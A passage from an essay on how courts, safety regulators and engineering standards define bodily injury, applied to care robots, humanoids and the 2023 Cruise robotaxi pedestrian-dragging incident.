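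Ireland's appeal raised a different difficulty, because section 47 requires an assault. An assault can be a battery, which is an unlawful use of force, or an act that makes someone expect immediate force. Steyn refused to extend "battery" to a silent telephone call. But he accepted that such a call could be an assault, depending on the facts, because it could make the victim fear that the caller might arrive at her door at any moment. Hope added that silence on the telephone differs from silence in a room, where the victim can see the other person and judge his manner. A caller who rings repeatedly without speaking tells the victim that he knows who and where she is.

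Ireland had only part of the fair warning that Justice Holmes thought the law owed even to a man who flew a stolen aeroplane across a state line. The Court of Appeal had decided *Chan-Fook* in October 1993, before the calls, so a lawyer could have told him that psychiatric illness might be bodily harm. The lawyer would have been less sure whether silence could be an assault. Ireland must have known that the calls were wrong, since he had a substantial record of making offensive ones, but this does not mean he knew they could bring years in prison.

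### The ponytail

Science was less decisive in the next case. In April 2005 Michael Smith sat on his former partner, Michelle Tether, and cut off her ponytail with kitchen scissors. The magistrates found he had no case to answer on the charge of causing actual bodily harm, because he had not bruised her or cut her skin and no expert had given evidence of psychiatric harm. On appeal, his counsel also argued, citing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, that hair above the scalp is dead tissue and so cannot be harmed.

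Sir Igor Judge, one of the three judges in *Chan-Fook*, rejected this argument in the High Court in *The Director of Public Prosecutions v Michael Ross Smith* (2006). No earlier decision dealt with hair, so he worked from a dictionary and what he called first principles. He held that hair is part of the body while it is attached, even if it is scientifically dead, and that it matters to a person's identity. Cutting off a substantial amount without consent can therefore be actual bodily harm, and so can covering hair with paint. Smith later pleaded guilty and went to prison for 12 months, according to the Birmingham Post.

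Sir Igor Judge also widened the word "harm". The court in *Chan-Fook* had called it a synonym for "injury", but he said that in ordinary language it extends to "hurt" or "damage". This made the word easier to apply to hair, which people speak of damaging but rarely of injuring. The lawyers Conway and Purcell, in *Phoney tales?*, thought the decision had developed the law slightly and "probably not very helpfully".

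Judges don't always accept arguments based on dictionaries. In *T v DPP* (2003), a defence lawyer noted that earlier cases excluded "transient" harm, found "momentary" listed as a synonym in a dictionary, and concluded that a momentary loss of consciousness could not be bodily harm. The judge called this approach flawed and went back to the words of the Act. The lawyer had defined a word that other judges had used to explain the statute, whereas Sir Igor Judge looked up the statute's own words. But he could not have learned from a dictionary whether dead tissue is part of a body.

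The ponytail case is relevant to the crushed prosthetic arm because a definition of injury limited to living tissue would exclude both. Judge's reasons, that hair is attached to the person and belongs to their identity, apply fairly well to an artificial arm that a patient wears every day, but less well to one lying on the bedside table, even though the patient may need it just as much. No court has to follow the comparison, since a prosthesis does not grow from the body, but attachment and identity are better questions for whoever must decide than whether the arm is alive.

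### Exceptions to the prohibition

A barber also cuts off hair, but this isn't a crime because the customer consents. For more serious harm, English law generally doesn't accept consent as a defence. In *Regina -v- Brown (Anthony)* (1993), the House of Lords upheld by three to two the convictions of men who had injured willing partners during sado-masochistic sex. Lord Templeman, in the majority, listed activities in which people may lawfully cause bodily harm with consent: surgery, ritual circumcision, tattooing, ear-piercing, and violent sports including boxing. He could not derive an answer about sado-masochism from this list, and said that whether to add it was a matter of policy and public interest.

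The defence proposed as a compromise that consent should excuse actual bodily harm but not serious injury. Lord Templeman objected that the participants could not foresee how badly someone would be hurt and that juries could not apply the distinction reliably. Lord Slynn, dissenting, would still have drawn the line there. A robot that has a patient's permission to grip hard in an emergency also has to estimate how severe an injury will be before causing it.

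Counsel also argued that the men had reasonably believed consent was a defence, so convicting them broke the European human rights rule against retrospective punishment. Templeman dismissed this argument in a few lines. Uncertainty in the law helped the defendants less than one would expect from Holmes's reasoning about fair warning.

The Court of Appeal faced another challenge to the list in *BM, R v* (2018). A tattooist in Wolverhampton had removed one customer's ear and another's nipple, and split a third customer's tongue, with their consent and without anaesthetic. His counsel called this a natural extension of tattooing and piercing, while the prosecution compared it to cosmetic surgery by someone who was not a surgeon.

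The comparisons with piercing and surgery are both partly right, since piercing also wounds people to change their appearance, and removing an ear is plainly surgery. The court preferred the comparison with surgery. A surgeon would have had to explain the risks of removing an ear, including hearing loss and facial paralysis, and give the patient two weeks to reconsider. A surgeon would also have watched for signs of a psychiatric disorder. The tattooist's customers had none of these protections, and the court held that their consent was no defence. Kingsley Napley's *Tongue splitting, ear removal and branding* (2019) records that he later pleaded guilty and received 40 months in prison.

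Lord Burnett, the Lord Chief Justice, admitted that the recognised exceptions were "at best ad hoc". He found that most of them either may bring some social benefit or cover activities that it would seem unreasonable to make a crime, but neither feature gives a test for new cases. He concluded that courts should add an exception only where it closely resembles an existing one, and should leave larger changes to Parliament, which can investigate policy questions more widely than is possible in a criminal trial.

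The court decided who may add to the list of exceptions without treating the list as complete, which is one way to manage the open-ended "unless" that Hart and Holton described. English judges had been bolder with the term "bodily harm" itself, which the Lords extended to psychiatric illness without waiting for Parliament. One can defend the difference on the ground that a judge who finds a harm within the statute is applying a prohibition that Parliament made, whereas a new exception takes protection away. But both steps involve policy, and a defendant may reasonably find it odd that judges defer to Parliament mainly when deference leads to a conviction.

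None of these cases directly covers the hard-padded robot. The nearest exception is medical treatment. The Court of Appeal in *BM* quotes Lord Mustill, the other dissenter in *Brown*, who said that surgeons need actual consent or, in an emergency, the substitute that the law supplies. He added that consent alone cannot explain why surgery is lawful, and put proper medical treatment in a category of its own. If that reasoning extends to care, a patient's agreement to a bruising grip would count for more when the grip is part of properly supervised care than when someone has bought a strong robot.

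### Two frightening flights

Courts can reach opposite results from the same words, as they have with international treaties on air travel. On 5 May 1983 an Eastern Airlines jet left Miami for the Bahamas and lost all three engines, one after another. The crew told the passengers that the plane would ditch in the Atlantic, then restarted an engine and landed safely. Passengers with no physical injuries sued for mental distress under the Warsaw Convention of 1929, which makes airlines liable for death, wounding or "any other bodily injury" (*lésion corporelle* in the French original). The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims in *Eastern Airlines, Inc. v. Floyd et al* (1991).

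On 1 March 2019 an engine exploded as a Laudamotion aircraft was taking off from London for Vienna. One passenger, BT, left by an emergency exit, and the blast from the other, still-running engine threw her several metres. She developed post-traumatic stress disorder and claimed about €6,850. The Montreal Convention of 1999, which had modernised the Warsaw rules, also required *lésion corporelle*. In *BT contre Laudamotion GmbH* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she could recover if her psychological injury was serious enough.

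| | US Supreme Court, *Floyd* | Court of Justice of the European Union, *Laudamotion* |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Warsaw, 1929 | Montreal, 1999 |
| Aim the judges relied on | Limiting airlines' liability to help a new industry grow | Protecting passengers and compensating them fairly, balanced against airlines' interests |
| Drafting history | A committee replaced a broad draft of 1925 with narrower words; no sign that anyone discussed mental injury | Proposals to add mental injury failed, but delegates did not want to hold back national courts that were starting to compensate it |
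| Purely mental injury | Excluded | Included if it affects general health and needs medical treatment |

The treaties' different purposes explain much of the difference between the rulings. In 1929 governments wanted to protect a young industry and capped an airline's liability at $8,300 per passenger, a low sum even then. By 1999 they were writing about consumers' interests. Both courts read the words according to what the signatories had wanted, so neither treated its treaty quite as Steyn had treated the Act of 1861. A treaty is a bargain between states, and Justice Marshall, who wrote the American opinion, refused to give passengers more than the evidence suggested the states had agreed to. An Israeli court had allowed such claims under the Warsaw Convention, partly because aviation and the law of damages had developed since 1929. Marshall replied that even a desirable policy could not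 replace evidence of what the signatories intended.

The courts also drew different conclusions from the fact that the treaties do not mention mental injury. Marshall reasoned that, because many countries in 1929 did not compensate people for purely mental injury, drafters who wanted to allow it would have said so. He pointed out that the drafters of a convention on rail travel had later added the word "mental" for this purpose. The European judges had stronger evidence that mental injury was excluded, since delegates at Montreal had proposed such wording without success, but they thought that the minutes did not rule out compensation.

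The European court accepted that the ordinary meaning of "bodily injury" does not cover a psychological injury unconnected with a physical one. Reading it otherwise, it wrote, would blur the distinction between the two. It still compensated BT, because passengers who suffer equally grave injuries in the same accident deserve equal treatment. The British and European courts thus reached similar results by different reasoning. Steyn treated the words as open and held that they cover psychiatric illness, while the European judges found a misfit, in that the words fall short of the treaty's purpose, and filled the gap.

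The airline could fairly complain that correcting the text in this way made it pay for something the court itself placed outside the normal meaning of the words. The new test for psychological injury is also stricter than the one for physical injury. A passenger must show that a psychological injury will not subside without medical treatment, whereas a bruise counts as a bodily injury even though it subsides on its own. The judges justified the stricter test as a protection against fraudulent claims.

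The decision also made the law less uniform, although both conventions aimed at uniform rules. The abstract of *Case Laudamotion*, in *Air and Space Law*, describes the ruling as a break with international case law. According to the law firm Stewarts, an Australian court in the earlier case *Casey v Pel-Air* compensated a passenger for depression caused by her physical injuries, but not for post-traumatic stress disorder caused by the accident itself. The European ruling would let a passenger recover for both.

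The purpose each court saw in its text, and how far it felt bound by what the drafters meant, mattered more than fairness to the defendant, which does not predict these results. The criminal courts read "bodily" broadly and sent people to prison, while the American court read it narrowly to protect an airline from paying damages.

### Deciding after the event

These rulings came years after the events, whereas E-BAR's airbags have to grip a falling person within a quarter of a second. The Supreme Court decided *Floyd* almost eight years after the flight, BT waited more than three and a half years for the European ruling, and the House of Lords decided Ireland's case about three years after his calls.

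The courts used this time to hear opposing arguments. BT won in an Austrian district court, lost on appeal, and went to the Austrian supreme court, which referred the question to the European judges. At each stage, lawyers had a reason to look for weaknesses in the other side's reading. A fast robot might also consider many competing readings of "injure" before the airbags inflate, but nobody with a stake in the answer, such as the patient, would be there to object to a reading or supply a fact the robot had missed.

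A court can also leave part of a question undecided. Lord Slynn stressed that Ireland's guilty plea had left open how immediate the feared violence must be, and the US Supreme Court left open whether passengers could recover for mental injuries that accompany physical ones. The judges could wait for a case that raised those points, but a robot holding a patient has to settle every point that its next movement depends on.

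A court's largest advantage is that it knows what happened. Hobhouse, Steyn and the European judges all required medical evidence of a psychological injury, which a psychiatrist can provide because the victim is already ill. A robot that follows a resident down a corridor at night has no access to a diagnosis she may receive two months later. It might estimate her risk of illness, but that risk depends on her history and on what other people do afterwards. The legal test is therefore useful for judging the robot's makers, but it is a poor instruction for the robot.

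The makers need to replace it with things the robot can detect, much as Bolli and Asada replaced "bruise" with a pressure. They could program the robot to stop approaching a person who backs away or tells it to leave, and to stay out of bedrooms at night unless someone calls. These rules would sometimes keep the robot away from a confused patient who needs help. European machinery law gives designers a separate reason to consider psychological stress.

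They could also argue some cases in advance. One group could argue that crushing a prosthesis or causing a depressive illness counts as injury, another could argue that it does not, and someone with authority could decide and record the reasons. The robot would then act on that decision. If a patient suffered a harm that nobody at the hearing had considered, a court would probably take a few years to decide whether it counted as injury.

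## Machine safety law, from the duty to fence to limits on contact force

Factory law is supposed to prevent injuries, whereas a criminal court has to wait until somebody is hurt. *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), the report of a British government committee under Lord Robens, traces the first legal duty to fence machines to 1844, when Parliament acted because women's clothing could catch in mill machinery. Lawmakers later added general duties to keep people safe, and engineers' committees now supply much of the detail, including limits on how hard a robot may touch somebody.

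### The grinding wheel

Section 14(1) of the Factories Act 1937 required that "every dangerous part of any machinery" be "securely fenced", unless its position or construction made it just as safe without a fence. Other sections covered engines and transmission machinery. If the nature of the work ruled out a fixed guard, a device that automatically kept the operator from touching the part was enough. The section made no exception for machines that fencing would make unusable.

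The Court of Appeal's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (1954) describes an accident that tested the duty to fence, at a steelworks near Chester in November 1951. Frost, a fitter with 25 years' experience, was grinding a four-inch piece of metal on a grindstone turning at about 1,450 revolutions a minute. A hood covered the top and back of the stone, and a rest for the metal stood in front, leaving six or seven inches exposed. The metal flicked forward and carried his thumb with it.

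The trial judge agreed that the grindstone was dangerous but held that it was securely fenced, because covering it completely would have made it useless. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed. Lord Justice Somervell, the third, thought that Parliament "cannot have intended to prohibit the use of rotating grindstones". He said that a lorry will also injure a man who steps out in front of it, and that Frost had done something nobody could reasonably have anticipated.

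The employers appealed again and lost. The official report of the House of Lords' *John Summers & Sons Ld. v. Frost* (1955) lists "Compliance with Act rendering machine unusable" among its subjects. LawTeacher's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* summarises the ruling: the unfenced stone posed a foreseeable risk of injury, so the duty to fence it was absolute. In 1919, according to Hansard, a judge had taken the same view of an earlier Act, even where fencing was commercially impracticable.

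Section 14(1) therefore combined a standard with a rule. The standard was the word "dangerous", which judges applied by asking whether somebody could reasonably foresee an injury. Lord Reid added that employers must allow for workers' lapses, as the case note *John Summers and Sons Ltd v Frost* records. The rule was that once a part counted as dangerous, nobody could weigh the cost of fencing it against the benefit.

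Somervell treated the result as a mismatch between the Act's words and its purpose. But if the purpose was to protect workers' hands, a ban on exposed grindstones served it well. The ban seems absurd only because people also want to grind metal, and the section made no allowance for that. "Do not injure" likewise makes no allowance for the care that a robot is there to provide.

British factories probably kept grinding metal after 1955, but for the next sixteen years employers who wanted to use an ordinary grindstone had to rely on nobody enforcing the section strictly. Ministers eventually made separate regulations for grinding wheels, which took effect on 2 April 1971, as Oldridge (1971) told the owners of lorry workshops in *The Abrasive Wheels Regulations 1970*.

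The duty to fence also missed dangers that it might easily have covered. From *Hindle v. Birtwistle* (1897) onwards, judges held that a fence had to keep the worker out of the machine but did not have to keep broken pieces in. The Robens report objects that "securely fenced" could have either meaning and that the judges had chosen the less safe one. In 1963 a speaker in the Commons complained that the Lords had been narrowing the section since 1946 (Hansard, 1963).

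Other words caused similar trouble. Judges held that a waterworks' filtration plant was a factory but its pump house was not, because pumping water was not making or adapting an article. They also held that a duty to keep floors in sound condition did not cover slippery floors, and that a duty to provide safe access to a workplace did not cover the workplace itself. Parliament corrected the last two only after people had lost cases.

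### General duties

The Robens committee thought that Britain had too much law of this kind. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations covered safety at work, and some dealt with processes that no longer existed. New regulations under the Factories Act and a similar Act for offices and shops took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one set took fifteen. Yet when inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months in 1966, they could attribute only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches of regulations.

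The committee proposed that an Act should begin with the employer's basic duty to provide a safe system of work, whether or not a regulation covered the hazard. Regulations would then state objectives. Codes of practice would describe how to meet them, and experts could revise these codes quickly. The law on air pollution already worked this way. It required chemical works to use "the best practicable means" of preventing harmful discharges, and the chief inspector published figures that would normally satisfy this requirement.

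Some of the committee's own evidence favoured detailed rules. After regulations for power presses came in during 1965, reported accidents at those machines fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. On Kaplow's account, power presses suit a rule because they resemble one another and injure people in similar ways. Accidents in building work, such as falls, dropped objects and trips over rubbish, happen in too many ways for a detailed rule to list.

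Trade unions worried that vague duties would be hard to enforce. Ashton (2022), in *Reflections on Robens*, quotes the Trades Union Congress's warning that safety would suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 adopted the general duties anyway but kept the power to make specific regulations. In Ashton's account, the trade-off for general duties was that employers had to ensure safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable".

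English judges had already explained that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after an unsupported section of a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under the 1974 Act, an accused employer must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

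This solves both problems with the old section. An employer can let people use a grindstone after taking every proportionate precaution, and must guard against flying fragments as well as trapped thumbs. But it is hard to know in advance what will be enough. Ragnar Löfstedt's review for the UK government, *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (2011), found overwhelming support for "reasonably practicable" among those who responded, but also general confusion about what it meant, with many small firms struggling to interpret it.

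The United States adopted a general duty in 1970 with a different limit. Employers must keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are causing or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm to their employees. To enforce this general duty clause, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible precaution would have removed or reduced it.

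The clause also covers hazards that have no specific rule. After a killer whale drowned a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida in 2010, OSHA used it to require barriers or a minimum distance between trainers and whales during shows. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2014. Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented, partly because close contact with whales was central to the show, as tackling is to football. His objection resembles Somervell's about the grindstone, and people may raise it again if a company sells a robot designed to lift, hold or wrestle with people.

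OSHA has no standard specific to robots, so it uses the general duty clause alongside older rules about guards and about cutting the power before maintenance. An industry safety standard can help OSHA prove that a hazard is recognised, but OSHA tends to rely on an older rule where one fits. In 2016 Regina Elsea went into a robot's work area at an Alabama car-parts factory to clear a fault, and the robot restarted and crushed her. The case against the factory rested largely on the rules about cutting the power and guarding machines.

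When a hospital uses a care robot, the American clause protects the nurse but not the patient, and it does not cover a bruise, which is not serious physical harm. The British Act also requires employers to protect people they do not employ, such as patients. It sets no minimum severity of harm, though a slight harm justifies less expensive precautions than a grave one.

### Broad requirements and technical standards

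European law now sets general duties and leaves the numbers to engineers. The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) lists essential health and safety requirements for anyone who sells machinery in the European market. It replaces a 2006 directive and is due to apply in full from January 2027. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, explains that the requirements let manufacturers choose the technical solution. Committees of engineers set out the details in harmonised standards, and the law presumes that a machine built to those standards meets the requirements they cover.

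A manufacturer may depart from a standard but then has to show in some other way that the machine is safe, which few will want to do. *Encoding the Enforcement of Safety Standards into Smart Robots* (Vecellio Segate and Daly, 2023) describes international industry standards on robots as "quasi-binding" in Europe for this sort of reason. The arrangement gives manufacturers most of the certainty of a rule without making a better design illegal, as section 14(1) might have done. But it also lets unelected committees decide what harm is acceptable.

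The Regulation does not rely on the word "robot", but its definition of machinery covers most robots, and several requirements are plainly meant for them. Designers must assess the risks of contact with moving parts and the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. Mahler gives the example of a robot so tall that it intimidates patients, children or old people. The courts that dealt with silent telephone calls and frightening flights required an illness or something close to it, but a designer who must reduce stress can make a robot shorter or slower without proof that a patient fell ill.

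The Regulation also covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which in practice mostly means machine learning. Such a machine must stay within its defined "task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it. If machine learning performs a safety function, such as triggering an emergency stop, an independent body must assess it before sale.

Mahler doubts that a task and movement space will be easy to define, because the user often decides what a robot does and where. Suppose a hospital's linen robot learns to open a heavy door by leaning on it, and a patient is standing behind the door. The robot is still carrying linen along its usual corridor, so it is arguably inside its defined space, but nobody assessed the risk of leaning on doors. Engineers can mark the limits of a corridor on a map far more easily than they can define the limits of a task described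 in words.

The Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines either to operate in a restricted zone or to be able to detect obstacles, depending on the manufacturer's risk assessment. It also requires that a human supervisor be able to remotely stop the machine or put it in a safe state. Mahler notes that the Regulation does not specify when someone must supervise, and leaves this to standards, other laws or the instructions for use.

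Vecellio Segate and Daly want to go further by having robots enforce safety rules on themselves and the people who work with them, adapting the rules to each situation. They suggest that this could be safer and cheaper than human supervision. It would also leave robots to decide the questions that make general duties difficult, such as how much money and time a hospital should spend on making a nurse safer.

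### How "do not injure" becomes a number

For most of their history, industrial robots worked behind fences, as section 14(1) would have required. In the 2000s manufacturers began selling lighter arms meant to share a workspace with people. Such an arm might be allowed to touch a worker by accident, so engineers needed to know how hard a touch could be before it counted as harm.

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016, answered with a table of limits for 29 points on the body. In 2025 ISO brought its material into a revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The limits depend on the kind of contact. In quasi-static contact the robot traps part of the body, for instance a hand against a table. In transient contact it strikes a part that can move away, and for most of the body the limits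 are then twice as high. Here are some of the 2016 values:

| Point on the body | Pressure when trapped (N/cm²) | Force when trapped (N) | Allowance for a brief blow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the forehead | 130 | 130 | none |
| Breastbone | 120 | 140 | double |
| Pelvic bone | 210 | 180 | double |
| Back of the weaker hand | 190 | 140 | double |
| Middle of the shin | 220 | 130 | double |

The pressure limits come from a study in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a flat metal probe, 1.4 centimetres square with rounded edges, against 100 healthy adult volunteers until each began to feel pain. The limit for each point on the body is the 75th percentile of the pressures recorded there. Read literally, this means about three-quarters of the readings showed pain at or below the pressure a robot may apply. The force limits come instead from a review of earlier research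 and aim to keep injuries below the level of a bruise.

The engineers used two meanings of harm, setting the pressure limits by pain that leaves no mark and the force limits by damage to the body. Courts had never needed to be so exact. The specification acknowledges that the evidence is thin, since the pressure values came from a single study and different equipment might give different results.

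A robot's designer cannot program a force directly into a collision, but can limit speed. The specification treats the body as a spring. When the robot hits a hand that is free to move, their energy of relative motion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, goes into compressing the spring, which stores $F^2/2k$. Setting these equal gives the highest permitted speed:

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{m_{\text{human}}} + \dfrac{1}{m_{\text{robot}}}}$$

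Here $F$ is the force limit, $k$ is the stiffness of the body region, and $\mu$ is the reduced mass, which combines the masses of the two colliding bodies. The specification uses an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre (75,000 N/m) for the hand. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts carrying 5 kg has an effective mass of 15 kg.

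The reduced mass is $1/(1/0.6 + 1/15)$, or about 0.58 kg. The force limit for a brief blow to the hand is twice 140 N, or 280 N, so:

$$v = \frac{280}{\sqrt{0.577 \times 75{,}000}} \approx 1.35 \text{ m/s}$$

That is about walking speed. A heavier robot would hardly change the answer, because the hand is light and would be knocked aside without absorbing most of the robot's energy.

If the hand is resting on a table, it can't move away, so a rough calculation should use the robot's whole 15 kg and the lower limit of 140 N. The permitted speed falls to about 0.13 m/s, a tenth of the earlier figure. An engineer who wants the faster speed has to make sure that nobody's hand can get trapped there, which depends on both the robot and the furniture around it.

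The permitted force also depends on the shape of the part that makes contact. If the robot hits the back of the hand with an edge that touches only 0.25 cm² of skin, the pressure limit for a brief blow, 380 N/cm², allows 95 N. The maximum speed is then about 0.46 m/s. Padding and rounded corners let a robot work faster because they spread the same force over more skin.

These limits would also be a problem for E-BAR, the robot that catches falling patients with airbags. To hold an 80 kg person by friction, it has to press on each side of the pelvis with about 770 N. Spread over 110 cm², this is 7 N/cm², a thirtieth of the pressure limit, but the force is more than four times the limit of 180 N. The hard-padded robot would exceed both limits. The specification was not written for care robots, so E-BAR does not break it. But a designer who borrowed the table without thinking would have to forbid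 a grip that caused no bruises in Bolli and Asada's trials, and let the patient fall.

This is a misfit like the one at the steelworks. The table was written for a factory arm that bumps into a worker, where the force does the worker no good, but when a patient is falling, the force prevents the injury.

### Beyond the table

Testing healthy adults made sense for factories, but it left out children and anyone ill or frail. A patient who takes blood-thinning drugs may bruise at a pressure that a volunteer barely noticed, and one with nerve damage may feel no pain before the skin breaks. In 2014, ISO acknowledged this gap in the introduction to its separate standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, saying that future editions might include more complete data for groups such as children, elderly people and pregnant women. ISO has since been revising the standard to cover service robots more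 generally.

Children are also shorter than adults, so a robot arm at the height of an adult's chest is level with a small child's face, where the 2016 table gives no extra allowance for a brief blow. A factory can train its workers to keep their heads out of the way, but a toddler may run up and hug the machine.

The table is also no use for a robot holding a knife, because the volunteers felt a blunt probe and their answers do not show when a blade starts to cut. The edge of a blade might touch a hundredth of a square centimetre of skin, and the formula would still permit a speed of about 2 centimetres a second. The table does not help with burns either, since they depend on temperature and time, and a hot pan can injure a patient without pressing on them. An engineer has to guard the tool, cool it or keep people away from it, and a robot that is safe with an empty gripper may need a fence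 once it picks up a kettle.

Humanoid robots undermine the older assumption that cutting a machine's power makes it safe. An ordinary robot arm usually stops and locks its brakes when it loses power. A two-legged robot must constantly adjust its balance to stay upright, so pressing the emergency stop may make it fall on the person who pressed it.

If a 70 kg humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 550 joules. The values for the chest, a brief force of 280 N and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, correspond to about 1.6 joules. A person underneath who absorbed only a hundredth of the fall's energy would still absorb more than three times that amount. Limiting the speed of the robot's arms does not reduce the energy of the fall, which comes from gravity.

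In 2025 an ISO working group took up the problem in a draft standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable. The group has to decide what such a robot should do instead of switching off. It might kneel, sit down or fall away from people, but each takes time and power, and may be impossible after the fault that made somebody press the stop button. The draft concerns industrial robots, so a humanoid in a nursing home would need further requirements even after the draft is finished.

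A dispute at the American company Figure AI shows how much now depends on tests that the public does not see. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025. According to his complaint, a malfunctioning humanoid had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The blow to the refrigerator hurt nobody, so it would not have counted under a pain threshold or a court's definition of bodily harm. A general duty to prevent foreseeable injury would still apply, because the robot could have been standing next to a person.

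## The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

Designers of humanoid robots have to decide what a machine should do when switching it off is dangerous. Makers of driverless cars faced the same problem earlier, because a car that stops after a crash may block a lane of moving traffic. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco, programmed its cars to pull over after many kinds of collision. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars pulled over after a collision while a woman was underneath it.

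Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators after the accident, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash itself. Cruise (2024) submitted the law firm's report to the California Public Utilities Commission, with Exponent's analysis as an annex. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre at Stanford University, cautioned that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. The timings below are therefore more reliable than any explanation of the software's behaviour.

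### From the crosswalk to the kerb

At about 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan on its left. They set off about 0.7 seconds after the light turned green. On the far side of the junction, a woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She took about 2.6 seconds to cross the robotaxi's lane and enter the Nissan's, where she paused about 0.6 seconds later. By then the robotaxi had reached 15.0 mph. The Nissan hit her 2.4 seconds after she left the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph.

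The Nissan threw her into the robotaxi's path and drove away. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the robotaxi steered right and braked aggressively. It still struck her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. That was faster than the robotaxi had been going when the Nissan hit her, so the brakes evidently had almost no time to work. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet (six metres), dragging her. She survived with serious injuries.

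Cruise maintains that its car could not have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent cites research showing that most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard straight ahead, and at 17.6 mph a car covers about 39 feet in that time. But a driver could have seen trouble coming earlier, when she was standing in front of a moving car in the next lane. Koopman, in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), argues that the robotaxi had several ways to avoid the first impact. Its sensors detected her 38.3 seconds before it hit her, but the software could not recognise that another car was about to hit her. The dragging is a separate matter either way, because it began after the robotaxi had stopped.

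### The rule and its missing exception

Cruise's procedure resembled the rule "after a collision, leave the traffic lane". The rule had a sound purpose, since a car stopped in the lane can cause a second crash or block an ambulance. A human driver who has scraped another car usually pulls over too. The manoeuvre aims for what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", which here meant standing still, out of active traffic.

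The rule already had exceptions. After an impact, the software sorted whatever the car had hit into one of two classes: motor vehicles and other large objects, or pedestrians, small objects and anything it could not identify. It also estimated how severe the collision was and whether it had happened at the front, rear or side. Depending on these results, the car either pulled over or stopped in place.

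In this case the software classed a frontal collision as a side collision, so the car pulled over. Cruise says the car would have made an emergency stop if the software had got the direction right. Cruise also names a mapping error as a contributing factor, since the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Pulling over could therefore do little to get the car out of the way of traffic.

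By the test for telling the three kinds of failure apart, this one was factual, because correct information would have prevented the dragging without any change to the rule. Dragging a person clearly counts as injuring her. But the rule was also faulty, because its exceptions depended on which side of the car had made contact, which is only a clue to where the person is now. A cyclist whom the car hits from the side can also end up under a wheel. The software could then classify the collision correctly, follow the rule and drag the cyclist. That failure would be a misfit, because better facts about the impact would not prevent it.

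The accident happened only because both faults were present. The mistake about direction would have been harmless under a better rule. If the car had perceived the direction correctly, the gap in the rule would have gone unnoticed until a different accident exposed it.

### Three possible remedies

The obvious exception, "do not move if a person is under the car", would probably have changed nothing on its own, because the software had lost track of the pedestrian.

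A more useful exception would be "after hitting a pedestrian, or anything you can't identify, stay still until you know where they are". The car seems to have had enough information to follow this rule, since Cruise says its software registered a side impact with a pedestrian. According to Koopman, the software then in effect stopped taking her into account before it began to pull over.

The second exception costs more in ordinary cases, because the car will sometimes block a lane when the person it touched is standing safely on the pavement. Let $c$ be the cost of waiting in the lane until somebody has checked, $H$ the extra harm of driving on with a person underneath, and $p$ the probability that a person is there. The car should wait if

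$$pH > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{c}{H}.$$

If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a city street for a few minutes (a figure chosen only for illustration), the car should wait whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds one in 10,000. The chance is far higher than that after the car has hit a pedestrian and lost sight of her. On a motorway, $c$ is larger because another vehicle may run into the stationary car, so the chance would have to be higher to justify waiting.

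The waiting would also be rare, since this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles. An exception that covered every bump would cause much more disruption, which Cruise had reason to worry about. San Franciscans had been complaining since 2022 about stranded robotaxis and interference with emergency vehicles, and those complaints may help explain why a company would favour a rule that moves cars out of the way.

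With better perception, robotaxis would block fewer lanes than if they stopped after every collision. Koopman notes that the woman's legs were partly in view of one of the robotaxi's cameras while it dragged her. A system that recognised them could have stopped the car at once, while still pulling over after harmless collisions. Such a system would need engineering work and probably more computing, and making it more sensitive would cause more false alarms. Its designers also can't know in advance which unusual posture or angle it will miss.

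Koopman also suggests that the car could have waited for a person to confirm remotely that it was safe to move. Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who monitored accidents. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either person. If the notes are accurate, people who could have recognised the danger were watching, but the car did not need their permission to move.

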